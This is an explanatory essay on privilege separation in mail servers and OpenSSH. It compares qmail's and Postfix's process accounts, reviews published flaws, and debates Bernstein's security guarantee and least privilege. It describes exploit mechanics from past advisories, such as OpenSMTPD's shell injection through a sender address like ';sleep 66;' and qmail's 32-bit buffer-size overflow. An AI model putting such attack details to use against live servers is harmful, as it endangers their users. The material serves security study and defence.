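qmail and Postfix are mail servers that split Sendmail's job among several programs, most of which run without root. Bernstein began writing qmail in 1995, and Wietse Venema released Postfix, which he wrote at IBM, in 1998. Both still need root for the task that made it hard to run Sendmail without root, which is delivering mail under the user ID of the person who receives it. They differ mainly in how they handle the rest. qmail's programs run under several accounts, while most of Postfix's share one, and this affects how much mail an attacker can reach after taking over one program.

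### A message through qmail

Suppose a stranger's server sends a message to Alice. A program such as inetd listens on port 25 and starts a new copy of qmail-smtpd for each connection, under the account `qmaild`. Each copy reads SMTP commands from its standard input and writes replies to its standard output. Bernstein explains that qmail-smtpd therefore needs neither root nor code for accepting connections.

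qmail-smtpd cannot write to the mail queue. It starts another program, qmail-queue, and passes it the message and the envelope, which holds the sender and recipient addresses. qmail-queue is qmail's only setuid program, and it runs as `qmailq`, the owner of the queued messages, rather than as root. It can still see the real user ID of whoever started it. In the source code of qmail, it uses this ID to label mail from `qmaild` as "from network", so an attacker who takes over qmail-smtpd cannot make it add the label for a local user instead.

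qmail's *INTERNALS*, a file that comes with the program, describes how qmail-queue avoids leaving half a message in the queue after a crash. It creates a file and uses the number that the filesystem assigns to that file, say 457, as the message's number. It writes the message to `mess/457` and the envelope to `intd/457`, then gives the envelope file a second name, `todo/457`. The message counts as queued only when that second name exists.

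qmail-queue then wakes the queue manager, qmail-send, by writing one byte to a named pipe, a special file that lets unrelated processes exchange data. Any local user can write to this pipe, according to Life with qmail's *Introduction*. That does little harm, because the byte only prompts qmail-send to look for new mail.

qmail-send runs as `qmails` and sorts the recipients into local and remote ones. To deliver Alice's message, it sends a command through a pipe to qmail-lspawn, which runs as root. The command has four fields: a delivery number, the message's number, the sender and the recipient. In qmail's *spawn.c*, the code that reads these commands accepts only digits and slashes in the message number and does not allow it to start with a slash. As a result, qmail-send cannot use it to name a file outside the queue. qmail-lspawn opens the message itself and checks that it is a regular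 file belonging to `qmailq`. A comment next to this check complains: "aaack! qmailq has to be trusted!"

The next steps are in *qmail-lspawn.c* from netqmail, a version of qmail that its users maintain. qmail-lspawn creates a child process, which looks for Alice in a database that the administrator can set up. If she is not there, the child runs qmail-getpw under another account, `qmailp`, to find her Unix account. The child then changes its group and user IDs to Alice's, stops if the user ID is 0, and runs qmail-local with the message as standard input.

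qmail-local reads Alice's delivery instructions and writes to her mailbox or runs the programs she has chosen. The result goes back through pipes to qmail-send as a success, a temporary failure or a permanent failure. Once every recipient is finished, another small program, qmail-clean, helps remove the message from the queue.

For a recipient on another machine, qmail-send gives the same kind of command to qmail-rspawn, which starts qmail-remote to send the message over SMTP. Both qmail-rspawn and qmail-remote run as `qmailr`. Within qmail, only qmail-lspawn and qmail-start run as root. qmail-start launches the four long-running daemons under their proper user and group IDs, according to Debian's *qmail-start*. It does not handle messages.

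This division has drawbacks. qmail-smtpd does not check whether a recipient exists, so it accepts mail for any name at a domain it serves, and qmail may have to send a failure notice later. Allman put SMTP inside Sendmail partly to avoid this. Life with qmail also notes that Sendmail can print a trace of an entire delivery because one program does everything, while qmail would need substantial changes to pass a request for a trace from program to program.

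### A message through Postfix

Postfix has a supervisor called master, which keeps running as root. It listens on port 25 and starts the other programs when there is work for them. Most of them switch to the `postfix` account before they handle any mail. They usually exit after serving a set number of requests (100 by default) or sitting idle for a while.

A worker called smtpd accepts the connection from the stranger's server. According to Postfix's *OVERVIEW*, it removes the SMTP wrapping and enforces some sanity checks. It then passes the addresses and the message to cleanup, which fills in missing headers and writes the message to the `incoming` queue. A helper program, trivial-rewrite, puts addresses into standard form. The queue manager, qmgr, then chooses a delivery program. It uses smtp, which runs as `postfix`, for a recipient on another machine, and local, which has root's rights,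 for Alice. These programs communicate through local sockets, named pipes and files in the queue.

local does the work that qmail divides between qmail-lspawn and qmail-local. It looks up Alice, opens her `.forward` file and writes to her mailbox. To do this, it changes its effective user ID to hers and afterwards changes it back. This is the temporary kind of drop, so an attacker who takes over local while it is acting as Alice can regain root. When Alice's `.forward` names a program, local starts a child process that gives up root for good before running it.

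When a local user submits mail, a command called postdrop writes the message to a directory named `maildrop`, and a daemon called pickup reads it from there and feeds it to cleanup, as O'Reilly's *How Messages Enter the Postfix System* describes. Ordinary users cannot write to `maildrop` directly, so postdrop runs set-group-ID with the rights of a group that may add files to the directory but not list it. Sendmail's developers later adopted a similar arrangement for mail from the command line.

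Postfix's programs are also designed to check what they read from the queue and from each other, rather than trust it. A Postfix queue file never contains an instruction to run a command or write to a particular file, whereas a Sendmail queue file could. Postfix's `local` program reads such instructions directly from the alias table or from `.forward`, where it can determine which user they belong to.

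The first release of Postfix had about 30,000 lines of code, not counting comments. According to an early Postfix security page, the security of such a complex system should not depend on a single mechanism. One additional layer is chroot, which confines a process to one part of the filesystem. The administrator can turn it on separately for most daemons, including smtpd and smtp. Chroot is described there as a considerable hurdle to a break-in, but not a guarantee against one.

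### What an attacker gains from each part

The table shows the account behind each job and what an attacker could reach by taking over the program that does it.

| Job | qmail | Postfix |
|---|---|---|
| Receive mail from the network | qmail-smtpd (`qmaild`): mail arriving through this account | smtpd (`postfix`): all queued mail |
| Write mail to the queue | qmail-queue (`qmailq`): all queued mail | cleanup (`postfix`): all queued mail |
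| Manage the queue | qmail-send (`qmails`): can read, discard or redirect all queued mail | qmgr (`postfix`): all queued mail |
| Send mail to other servers | qmail-remote (`qmailr`): can read all queued mail and alter outgoing mail | smtp (`postfix`): all queued mail |
| Start local deliveries | qmail-lspawn (root): the whole machine | local (root): the whole machine |
| Write to Alice's mailbox | qmail-local (Alice): her mail and files | local (root): the whole machine |

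The biggest difference is in the program that strangers connect to, which in qmail is qmail-smtpd. An attacker who takes it over mostly gains access to a message they were already sending. But other copies of qmail-smtpd run under the same account, `qmaild`, and some systems let a process inspect and change the memory of another process with the same user ID. On those systems the attacker could also read or alter mail arriving over other connections. The attacker can't read or alter mail already in the queue, because `qmaild` has no access to it.

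Postfix runs smtpd under the same account that owns the mail queue, so an attacker who takes over smtpd can read, change or delete every message waiting there. Using chroot does not prevent this, because Postfix confines its daemons to the queue directory itself. It does keep the attacker away from most other files on the machine.

qmail and Postfix are more alike on the sending side. Bernstein's *The qmail security guarantee* claims that an intruder who controls qmail-smtpd, qmail-send, qmail-rspawn and qmail-remote still cannot take over the system, and that qmail's accounts are safe from each other. But ten years after qmail 1.0, Bernstein pointed out that an attacker who takes over qmail-remote can steal and corrupt the system's outgoing mail, even if strong cryptography protects every network connection, and he called this a security disaster.

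The damage could extend beyond outgoing mail. qmail-remote and qmail-rspawn both run under the `qmailr` account. That account must have permission to read queued messages because qmail-rspawn opens them by name, although Packt's *The overall structure of qmail* says that qmail-remote cannot read the queue. The same directory also holds undelivered incoming messages.

qmail-getpw is another part with more power than its account suggests. `qmailp` has few rights of its own, but the process that delivers Alice's mail takes its user ID from qmail-getpw's output, and the only user ID it refuses is 0. An attacker who took over qmail-getpw could therefore make a delivery run as any user except root.

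qmail exposes less code to attacks that lead directly to root. The two source files that make up most of qmail-lspawn have fewer than 500 lines between them, not counting library functions, and they never parse a message or a user's delivery instructions. qmail-lspawn resembles the monitor in a privilege-separated login server, since it accepts one kind of request and checks each field. Postfix's local does more in a process that can return to root, including interpreting `.forward` files. On the other hand, smtpd does not talk to local directly in normal operation. An attacker who takes over smtpd still has to find a flaw in local, or in another program with more rights, to gain root.

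### Flaws in Postfix

Three of Postfix's published flaws show where its structure helps. In 2008 Sebastian Krahmer reported a flaw in local delivery (CVE-2008-2936). Postfix accepted a symbolic link as a mailbox if the link belonged to root. On Linux and some other systems, local users could give such a link a second name inside a mail directory they could write to. Postfix would then append mail to the file the link pointed to, even if that file belonged to root. The separate accounts did not help, because the mistake was in the part that had root's rights.

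A memory error in smtpd (CVE-2011-1720) is a better test of the design. It affected servers that used the Cyrus SASL library for certain login methods. A remote attacker could crash smtpd, and the developers could not rule out that the attacker could also run code in it, which would have run as `postfix`. The same kind of error in a Sendmail daemon running as root would have put the whole machine at risk. In Postfix, it would have exposed the queued mail, but the attacker would have needed a second flaw to threaten the rest of the machine.

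In 2023 researchers at SEC Consult described SMTP smuggling, which affected Postfix (CVE-2023-51764) as well as Sendmail and Exim. Mail servers differed in which characters they treated as the end of a message. An attacker could use this difference to hide a second message inside the first, with a forged sender that the receiving server would accept. Dividing a mail server into processes does not prevent this attack, because the attacker does not need to take over any of them.

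None of these three flaws gives a remote attacker root by itself.

### How OpenSMTPD ran a stranger's command as root

OpenSMTPD, the OpenBSD project's mail server, also uses privilege separation. A parent process runs as root and starts several others to handle tasks such as network connections and the queue. Qualys' *LPE and RCE in OpenSMTPD* (January 2020) nevertheless described a flaw (CVE-2020-7247) that let attackers run shell commands as root. In the default configuration, which accepts mail only from the same machine, the attacker needed local access. If the administrator had enabled mail from outside, anyone on the network could exploit the flaw.

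The attack starts with the sender's address, which one of Qualys's examples gives as `;sleep 66;` with no domain. OpenSMTPD's address-checking function should have rejected this address, because semicolons and spaces are not allowed in the part before the @ sign. But when that part was invalid and the domain was empty, the function filled in the server's default domain and reported the address as valid.

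OpenSMTPD later inserted the address into a command line for `mail.local`, the program that writes to mailboxes. A second safeguard replaced certain dangerous characters, such as `$` and `|`, with colons. It didn't replace semicolons or spaces, since the first check should have kept them out. OpenSMTPD then passed the command line to a shell, which treats a semicolon as a break between commands. The shell therefore ran `sleep 66` as a separate command with root's rights.

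`sleep 66` only makes the machine wait, and the 64-character limit on that part of an address leaves little room for a command that does more. Qualys avoided the limit by borrowing an idea from the Morris worm, which had used Sendmail's debug command to run the body of a message as a script. OpenSMTPD passes the message to the delivery command as standard input, so a short command in the address can skip the headers and have a shell run the rest.

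The attacker did not have to take over any of OpenSMTPD's processes, because the bad address passed from the unprivileged side to the privileged side as ordinary data, in a request that the parent was built to carry out. On his blog flak, the OpenBSD developer Ted Unangst traces this partly to the history of mail delivery. Administrators can choose their own delivery program, and some use a chain of several commands, which only a shell can run. He adds that the parent still mostly trusts the less privileged processes and will execute the commands and arguments it receives. If so, an attacker who took over one of those processes could probably have gained root by sending the parent a command.

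qmail handles the same step differently. A request to qmail-lspawn has no field for a command. qmail-lspawn always runs qmail-local, and it passes the sender's address as a separate argument without using a shell, so `;sleep 66;` would remain an odd-looking address. This follows one of Bernstein's design rules, "Don't parse". He warned that when one program turns structured data into a line of text for another program to interpret, the two often disagree about what the text means, and attackers can exploit the disagreement.

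Qualys also addressed the message to root in both of its demonstrations. qmail accepts mail for root but never runs qmail-local with user ID 0. An unprivileged account has to handle the delivery, typically through an alias that the administrator sets up, as *Life with qmail* explains.

OpenSMTPD released version 6.6.2p1 to fix the flaw and urged users to upgrade as soon as possible. Gilles Chehade, one of its developers, argued in *OpenSMTPD advisory dissected* (2020) that the project should also limit the damage from similar bugs in future, and discussed what could have stopped the attacker from gaining root access despite the bug.

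The following month, Qualys' *LPE and RCE in OpenSMTPD's default install* (2020) reported a similar bug (CVE-2020-8794), a memory error dating from December 2015 in the code that sends mail to other servers. It too let a remote attacker run shell commands. In versions from before May 2018, the commands could run as any user except root. That month the developers switched OpenSMTPD to a new configuration language, which let attackers run the commands as root and also made the first flaw exploitable.

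## Did qmail's security guarantee hold, and did privilege separation earn it?

In March 1997 Bernstein offered $500 to the first person to publish a verifiable security hole in the current version of qmail. Nobody has collected the money. But in 2020 Qualys showed that a stranger could run commands on a machine with Debian's qmail package by sending it a very large message. Bernstein blamed the scripts that start qmail, not qmail itself. By then he had also stopped believing that qmail's separate accounts had made it secure, and in 2007 he had credited its record to a low number of bugs.

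### What the guarantee covered

Bernstein's example of a qualifying hole was a way for a user to take over another account through qmail. In his 2007 paper, he raised the offer to $1,000 and summed up the promise by saying that users "can't exploit qmail to steal or corrupt other users' data". A group of qmail users had also offered $1,000 for one year under similar rules. Nobody claimed that prize either, and the money went to the Free Software Foundation.

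The guarantee excludes problems outside qmail, such as operating system bugs, weaknesses in network protocols, and bugs in scripts that users run from their `.forward` files. Bernstein thought it silly to blame qmail if a system was vulnerable before anyone installed it. He also excluded qmail's lack of encryption, as well as denial-of-service attacks, which make a service unavailable. He wrote that every mail server is vulnerable to these attacks and that fixing this would mean overhauling several major protocols.

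Bortzmeyer (2010), in *Quelques pensées de Bernstein sur la sécurité*, argues that prizes like qmail's prove little, because people may not have looked very hard for flaws and the program's author writes the rules. He accepts that no program can fully withstand a flood of traffic from thousands of machines. But some denial-of-service attacks need very little traffic, and a program can avoid those, so he sees no reason for the rules to exclude all denial-of-service attacks. He says someone had already reported such a flaw in qmail, and Bernstein had refused to count it.

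Bernstein also argued with Venema, the author of Postfix, about whether a server should itself limit how much memory a stranger can make it use. Venema considered it a bug for a program to allocate memory without its own limit. Bernstein replied that Sendmail and other common servers did the same, and that Unix already lets an administrator limit each process's memory.

### Lengths that do not fit in 32 bits

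In May 2005 the security researcher Georgi Guninski reported three flaws in qmail on 64-bit machines. All three arise because qmail stores lengths as 32-bit numbers, which cannot go above 4,294,967,295, while a 64-bit machine with enough memory can hold a longer text. An attacker would need a process that could use more than 4 GB of memory, according to *64 bit qmail fun* (Guninski, 2005).

The flaw that later mattered most (CVE-2005-1513) is in the function that enlarges a text buffer. When the buffer is full, qmail asks for the length it now needs plus one eighth, so that it does not have to enlarge the buffer again for every new character. It also adds a small constant. In one of Guninski's tests, qmail-smtpd had filled a buffer of about 4 billion bytes and needed room for one more:

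| Step | Bytes |
|---|---|
| Length needed | 4,030,573,940 |
| One eighth of that, rounded down | 503,821,742 |
| Constant | 30 |
| Correct new size | 4,534,395,712 |
| Size after wrapping at 2³² | 239,428,416 |

qmail therefore reserved about 239 million bytes and began copying 4 billion bytes into them. The sum wraps whenever the needed length exceeds about eight ninths of 2³², or roughly 3.8 billion bytes. Below that, the function works correctly, which helps explain how the error stayed in such careful code.

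The other two flaws involve signed numbers, which use half their range for negative values. qmail-smtpd looks for the first space in a command and stores its position as a signed 32-bit number. In another test the space was at position 3,036,683,523, but qmail stored it as −1,258,283,773 and then wrote a zero byte far outside the buffer.

Guninski added that this flaw was exploitable on FreeBSD, and on 31 May he reported that it gave root access through the qmail package's server for POP3, a protocol for collecting mail. In his demonstration he took control of the process's execution but only made it stop at a harmless instruction. The test machine had 20 GB of memory and swap space combined, though he thought about 10 GB would probably be enough.

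On the guarantee page, Bernstein denied the claim, arguing that 32-bit lengths were enough because "nobody gives gigabytes of memory to each qmail-smtpd process." In 2007, however, he said the closest qmail had come to a security hole was the overflow of an unchecked counter, which Guninski had pointed out. The standard configuration limited memory and so kept the counter small, but he admitted that the same operation elsewhere could easily have caused a disastrous bug.

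### The 2020 exploit

Qualys' *Remote Code Execution in qmail (CVE-2005-1513)* (2020) reports that the company's researchers rediscovered the three flaws during an audit, still unfixed after fifteen years. The audit supported Bernstein on qmail-smtpd, because every qmail package that Qualys examined limited that program's memory, to about 7 MB on Debian 10. But none limited the memory of qmail-local, the program that delivers a message to a local user.

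A stranger can reach qmail-local by sending mail to someone on the machine. The memory limit on qmail-smtpd does not block huge messages, because qmail-smtpd passes each message on as it arrives without holding all of it in memory, and qmail sets no maximum message size by default. When qmail-local read a header line of nearly 4 GB, the calculated buffer size wrapped around, and qmail-local copied the line into a buffer of about 512 MB. Qualys turned this into a reliable exploit that worked locally and remotely. It needed 4 GB of disk space and 8 GB of memory.

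qmail-local runs under the recipient's user ID, so the attacker chooses an account by choosing the address. Qualys could run commands under almost any account. The exceptions were root, because qmail never delivers mail as root, and a few system accounts that do not own their home directories. The separation therefore limited the damage, since the same overflow in a delivery program running as root would have given away the whole machine. It did much less for the machine's ordinary users, whose mail and files were all within the attacker's reach.

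A low memory limit on every qmail service blocks all three flaws. An administrator can also set a maximum message size, but only qmail-smtpd checks it, so this does not stop a local attacker. Qualys wrote a patch that makes qmail refuse any single memory request of about 268 million bytes or more, well below the size at which the arithmetic overflows. The developers of notqmail, a community continuation of qmail, wrote their own patches and began working through all of qmail's integer overflows. Debian's *CVE-2005-1513* lists two security advisories for that flaw.

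The audit also found two smaller flaws in qmail-verify, a third-party program in Debian's package that checks whether a recipient exists. One let invalid addresses through (CVE-2020-3811). The other was that qmail-verify failed to drop root before looking in users' home directories for the files that define their extra addresses (CVE-2020-3812). A local user could replace one of these files with a link to any path, then ask about the address. The user could tell from the answer whether a file existed there, even in a directory closed to them, but not what it contained.

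Sendmail had the same problem with `.forward` files. Bernstein designed qmail to avoid it, but the add-on qmail-verify had it too. Qualys's patch makes qmail-verify take on the user's groups and user ID before it looks for the file, and switch back afterwards, so the kernel refuses to follow the link into a private directory.

### Who was responsible for the missing limit?

In a statement to Qualys, Bernstein said that the guarantee page had mentioned the 32-bit assumption for many years. He ran each of his qmail services with a memory limit of about 12 MB and recommended that others do the same. When Guninski asked on a mailing list whether Bernstein had paid the bounty, Qualys answered that he had not, because he considered this a vulnerability in the operating system's startup scripts. Qualys added that the bounty would belong to Guninski in any case.

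This argument has some merit. Unix has a standard way to limit a process's memory, and the packagers were already using it for qmail-smtpd. Solar Designer, who tried not to take sides on the bounty, noted that for about 25 years a few gigabytes had been far more than qmail needed. He called that an impressive lifetime for a program its author had effectively abandoned more than twenty years earlier.

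But Solar Designer also searched the files of qmail 1.03 and found nothing saying that it needs a memory limit to run safely. The only mention he could find was on the guarantee page, in Bernstein's reply to Guninski, which denied a claim but gave no instructions and named only qmail-smtpd. qmail's home page advertised "No random limits" for mailing lists and header lines "limited only by memory". An administrator who read this would have had little reason to limit qmail-local's memory.

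*Short notes on qmail security guarantee* (Guninski, 2020) made the same complaint about the documentation, and added that machines keep getting more memory and that nobody should distribute software with known vulnerabilities. Solar Designer disputed some of its details, including a claim that phones already had 32 GB. Michal Zalewski thought it acceptable for a program's security to depend on an unusual limit, as long as the program sets the limit itself or checks for it and stops if it is missing. Otherwise, he wrote, the developer cannot blame others, even if a README file contains a warning.

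Zalewski's rule is hard to argue with, given how little work it would have taken. Bernstein's reason for the exclusions also counts against him. He would not accept blame for a system that was vulnerable before anyone installed qmail, but a Debian machine without qmail did not have this hole. The exploit also let a stranger take over another account through qmail, which is close to the example he gave in 1997. The guarantee failed for qmail as people installed it. It holds only if a memory limit on every service counts as part of qmail, and until 2020 most users had no way of knowing that.

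Pat Cahalan had made a more general version of this objection in a comment on Bruce Schneier's blog post *Thoughts on the Security of qmail* (2007). He argued that qmail's practical security depended on trusting the system around it, while Bernstein treated any failure of that system as somebody else's fault. Cahalan therefore called the guarantee "basically worthless". That seems too harsh, because the offer probably did encourage people to look for holes, and the one they eventually found needed more memory than most machines had in 1997.

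### Bernstein's case against least privilege

Whether qmail's separate accounts deserve credit for its record is a different matter, and Bernstein himself thought they did not. In his 2007 paper, Bernstein imagines a computer whose software has one bug in every N words of code and 10,000N words in total, and so about 10,000 bugs. Some of them are security holes. He accepts three ways to make progress:

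- reduce the number of bugs in a given amount of code
- reduce the amount of code needed to do the job
- reduce the amount of trusted code, meaning code whose bugs can violate the user's security requirements

Programmers can use more labor-intensive methods to remove bugs when security depends on only a small amount of code.

Least privilege is not on Bernstein's list. He calls the principle "fundamentally wrong", because taking rights away from a program may reduce the damage from a hole but almost never fixes the hole. His example is a helper program in Netscape, an early web browser, that looked up websites' network addresses through the Domain Name System (DNS). In 1996 Goldberg, Wagner, Thomas and Brewer confined such programs so that the DNS helper could not reach the local disk. A later bug in a DNS library still let an attacker take over the helper, give the browser false addresses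 from then on, and steal the user's web connections, all without access to the disk. Programmers still had to fix bugs in the helper, just as they had before the confinement.

To make the helper untrusted in Bernstein's sense, programmers would have to prevent one source's data from changing another's. They would have to redesign the program to do that, whereas a rule about disk access can be added from outside.

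jpegtopnm, which turns a compressed JPEG picture into a bitmap, is an easier case. Bernstein would run it in what he calls an "extreme sandbox". The program gets a user ID that no other process is using and an empty directory as its whole filesystem. It cannot open files or network connections or create other processes, and it has a fixed amount of memory. All it can do is read the JPEG and write the bitmap. An attacker who takes it over with a malicious picture can produce any bitmap, but could have done that anyway by sending a different picture. Bugs in jpegtopnm then no longer matter for security, assuming that the kernel enforces the restrictions and the processor does not leak secrets between processes. (Bernstein called the second assumption debatable. In 2018 the Meltdown and Spectre flaws showed that he was right to.)

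Ariel Berkman, following Bernstein's suggestions, rebuilt the picture viewer xloadimage as a series of such filters. The method is harder to apply when a program combines data from several people. In a list of message subjects, for instance, each sender may control only their own line. Bernstein's approach is to process each subject separately and combine them as late as possible, so that only the final step needs trusted code.

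By this standard qmail did badly. Bernstein says he failed to put any of its code in a sandbox like this, so a bug anywhere could have been a security hole. He regretted having drawn attention to how little of qmail could affect root's files, since almost all of it could affect ordinary users' files or mail. He knew of four bugs in the qmail 1.0 releases, none of them a security hole. He attributed qmail's security record entirely to this low bug count and wrote that minimising privilege "didn't help at all".

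Bernstein did give splitting the program some credit, but for a different reason. qmail's processes cannot change each other's variables, and each has relatively little data to keep track of, which leaves fewer chances for mistakes. An early version of qmail had the kind of mistake he meant. He had written a function for a program that sends one message and exits, and it stored the message's date in a variable shared across the program. When he reused the function in qmail-send, which runs continuously, the date of one failure notice carried over into the next. By this reasoning, separate processes helped prevent bugs, and would have done so even if they had all run under the same user account.

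### What the exploit shows about separation

Many readers accepted Bernstein's goals but not his attack on least privilege. John Simpson, commenting on Schneier's post, thought it better both to write good code and to arrange it so that future bugs do less harm. *Qmail retrospective*, a programmer's review of the paper, compares an attacker who crashes an online shop with one who steals its customers' names, addresses and card details. Someone has to fix the bug in either case, but the shop would much prefer the crash. On his blog, Adrian Colyer (2018) accepted the overall argument but was not sure about Bernstein's claim that least privilege brings a system no closer to being secure.

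Others thought Bernstein was contradicting himself, because the jpegtopnm sandbox works entirely by taking rights away. A reader who discussed the paper in LWN's *Daniel Bernstein* (2007) thought he seemed to be asking for the tight compartments that defenders of layered security already recommend. But another commenter on Schneier's blog defended the distinction, arguing that untrusted code cannot violate the user's security at all, while code with the least privilege it needs can still violate it "a bit". Both approaches use the same tools, but Bernstein objects to stopping once a program has only the rights it needs, without asking what an attacker could do with those rights.

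Until 2020 there was little evidence from qmail's record to settle this dispute. As far as anyone knew, no attacker had taken over one of its processes through a bug in qmail, so the separate accounts had never had anything to contain. That fits Bernstein's claim that they had not helped, but it doesn't show that they would be useless against a later bug.

When such a bug did turn up, the accounts kept the attacker from becoming root directly, as defenders of least privilege would expect. But this was not enough to meet the guarantee, because the attacker could still steal and corrupt other users' data. Bernstein had said in 2007 that almost any of qmail's code could harm ordinary users, and that only the absence of bugs protected them.

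Separation also helps less when every part contains the same mistake. qmail-smtpd, qmail-local and the POP3 server share the same text-handling functions, so one wrong assumption about lengths affected programs with very different rights. If Guninski's report about the POP3 server was correct, an attacker could have gained root on a machine that ran it with enough memory. A POP3 server has to check passwords, and the part Guninski attacked ran as root while reading the stranger's commands.

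The episode also weakens Bernstein's claim that a low number of bugs fully explained qmail's security. qmail-smtpd contained the overflow too, but a memory limit imposed by the operating system kept it from being a security hole there, without fixing the bug. Such a limit takes away a resource that the program has no legitimate need for, which is the kind of effort Bernstein calls a distraction.

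Bernstein's stricter kind of sandbox would probably have stopped the 2020 exploit as well. The code that overflowed reads a message's headers to check whether qmail has already delivered the message to the same address, which would mean the message is looping. The code needs only one message as input and only has to return yes or no. If it ran in a process restricted like jpegtopnm, an attacker who took it over could only return the wrong answer about their own message.

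## How does OpenSSH keep its network-facing code away from root, and has that held?

qmail's POP3 server read strangers' commands as root because it had to check passwords. sshd, the OpenSSH login daemon, has to check passwords too, and it needs root for as long as a session lasts. Since 2002 it has split the work on each connection between a privileged monitor and an unprivileged worker. As far as anyone has reported, flaws in the worker have stayed there. The serious failures have come from a race in the privileged code, a malicious library and, in November 2026, the password check itself.

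Provos and colleagues credit two earlier programs, Chris Evans's FTP server vsftpd and Solar Designer's POP3 server popa3d, with using unprivileged child processes. OpenSSH went further by letting the unprivileged process become the user who logs in, and by keeping a privileged process available for the rest of the session.

### One login, step by step

Suppose Alice logs in with a password. The listening process, which runs as root, accepts her connection on port 22 and creates a monitor for it. The monitor creates the worker before either of them reads anything from her computer. The worker changes its root directory to an empty directory where it cannot create files, and this becomes its whole filesystem. It then switches its group and user IDs to those of an account that nothing else uses. It changes its root directory first because only root can do that.

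Workers for different connections share this account, as copies of qmail-smtpd do. OpenSSH relies on the kernel to stop one worker from reading another's memory. When a process switches from root to another user ID, the kernel marks it, and from then on only root can send it signals or inspect its memory.

The worker does most of the work of the SSH protocol, including parsing packets and encrypting data. When it needs something that only root can do, it sends the monitor a request over a private socket. Each request begins with a 32-bit length and an 8-bit number for its type. These are the main requests in Alice's login:

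| What the worker asks for | What the monitor returns | When the monitor allows it |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers for the key exchange | A suitable set from `/etc/moduli`, which the worker cannot open | At the start, once |
| A signature on the key exchange | A signature made with the server's private key | At the start, once |
| Whether `alice` may log in | Yes or no | After the key exchange, once |
| Whether her password is correct | Yes or no | After the user check |
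| A terminal | A file descriptor | After login |

The monitor tracks how far the login has progressed. At the start it accepts only the first two requests, then only the user check, and then the requests for authentication. If the worker sends a request not allowed at that point, the monitor exits. An attacker who has taken over the worker can therefore reach very little privileged code at any one time.

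The monitor also stores the results of earlier requests, including the approved user name, so the worker should not be able to get Alice approved and then log in as Bob. For login methods that use a challenge, the monitor creates the challenge itself. If it accepted one from the worker, an attacker could reuse an old challenge with a previously recorded answer. Logging in with a public key takes two requests. On the first, the monitor checks whether the key may be used for this account, and on the second, whether the client's signature is valid and covers the right data.

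MIT CSAIL's notes call the signing request slightly worrisome. An attacker who controls a worker can get a signature from the server's real key and might use it to impersonate the server on another connection. But the attacker can't collect signatures for future connections, because each signature has to cover fresh random values.

### Three types of request

Provos and colleagues sort the requests by what the worker gets back. Most are *informational* requests, which return data such as a signature or a yes-or-no answer.

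A *capability* request returns a file descriptor. These capabilities are unrelated to Linux capabilities. Alice's shell, for example, needs a pseudo-terminal, a software stand-in for a physical terminal. Creating one means opening a device that belongs to root and making Alice its owner. The monitor does this and passes the open descriptor to the worker.

The descriptor has to be sent in a control message because a descriptor number is valid only within its own process. When the worker receives the message, the kernel adds an entry for the same open file to the worker's table of open files. The worker can then use this terminal but gains no right to open another.

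A *change of identity* is the hardest request for the monitor to fulfil. Once the monitor accepts Alice's password, the worker should continue with her rights so that she can reach her files. But the worker cannot switch to her user ID because it is no longer root, and the monitor cannot send it a user ID the way it sends a file descriptor. The worker therefore exits, and the monitor creates a new process that starts as root and switches permanently to Alice's IDs.

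The new worker has to continue Alice's encrypted session where the old one stopped. Before exiting, the old worker sends the monitor its encryption and authentication algorithms with their secret keys, its packet counters, any network data still in its buffers, and the compression state. The new worker, not the monitor, unpacks this data, so if an attacker has corrupted it, the damage happens in a process that has only Alice's rights.

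Compression caused the most trouble. OpenSSH used the zlib library, which shortens data by referring back to earlier parts of the stream, so a new worker needed that history to decompress the client's data. It also needed zlib's blocks of memory at their original addresses, because the blocks refer to each other by address. Provos and colleagues replaced zlib's memory functions with their own to put these blocks in memory shared with the monitor. According to MIT CSAIL, this code was complex and had bugs. The developers removed it in 2016, when they stopped compressing data before login.

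Provos and colleagues also considered a design that avoids exporting state. The first worker would keep handling the encryption, and the monitor would create a second process to run Alice's shell. They rejected it because it needs an extra process for every login and more copying of data. They also thought it would add little security unless the server restricts which commands a user may run, since someone who has logged in can normally run any command.

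In 2013 Markus Friedl, who had helped write the 2003 paper, found a bug that fits this exception (CVE-2013-4548). It was a memory error that occurred after login, in the code for a new encryption mode. The bug might have let a user limited to certain commands escape that limit, but it did not give them root.

### What the split cost and what it contained

To split OpenSSH, Provos and colleagues changed only about 2 percent of its existing code, or 950 of 44,000 lines. Many of these changes wrapped a function call so that it could go to the monitor. They also added about 3,000 lines for the monitor and for packing data. They first had to clean up the interfaces between parts of the program, which they say made the existing code easier to understand and audit.

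They measured the speed on a 1.13 GHz laptop. Without compression, logging in with a public key took 0.774 seconds with privilege separation and 0.767 without it, and transferring a 10 MB file took 1.994 seconds instead of 1.989. All the differences, with and without compression, were smaller than the margins they gave for the measurements. This is unsurprising, because the worker and the monitor never exchange large amounts of data.

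They also found that 67.7 percent of about 26,000 lines, including code from zlib and the OpenSSL cryptography library, run without privilege. For OpenSSH's own code, the figure is about 75 percent. The monitor itself is only 900 lines, but the privileged side also uses more than 4,000 lines from OpenSSL.

Finally, they looked at five earlier flaws, each of which could have given an attacker root in the undivided program:

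| Flaw | Did the attacker have to log in first? | Rights the attacker would get after the split |
|---|---|---|
| Integer overflow in code that detects an attack on SSH version 1 | No | The worker's |
| Memory error in zlib | No | The worker's |
| Error in challenge-response login | No | The worker's |
| Off-by-one error in code for channels, the separate streams within a connection | Yes | The user's own |
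| Error in passing on Kerberos login tickets | Yes | The user's own |

Some of these flaws are better evidence because they were unknown when the researchers built the split, so nobody could have designed it around them. The zlib flaw was in a separate library, so an audit of OpenSSH's own source could not have found it.

### Are bugs spread evenly?

Provos and colleagues estimate from the line count that two thirds of newly found bugs will not lead to extra privilege. Their "back of the envelope analysis" assumes that errors are spread fairly evenly through the code.

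All five flaws the paper lists were in unprivileged code. If each flaw independently had a 67.7 percent chance of being there, all five would be there about 14 percent of the time. Five flaws are therefore too few to rule out that flaws are evenly spread through the code, and the paper doesn't present the list as complete.

A bigger problem is that the estimate treats all lines as equally exposed. The worker handles anything a stranger sends, while the monitor reads a few short requests with a fixed structure. MIT CSAIL therefore lists exposure to attack separately from the number of lines. A memory error in the worker is usually much easier to reach than one in the monitor, so the split probably limits the damage from more than two thirds of the memory errors attackers can use.

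Privilege separation does not protect against wrong authentication decisions. The code that decides whether a password is correct has to be on the privileged side, because an attacker who took over the worker could otherwise accept any password. Authentication takes up 803 lines in the 2003 count, or about 3 percent of the total, but one wrong decision there can let an attacker in without any memory error.

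### Flaws in the monitor's interface

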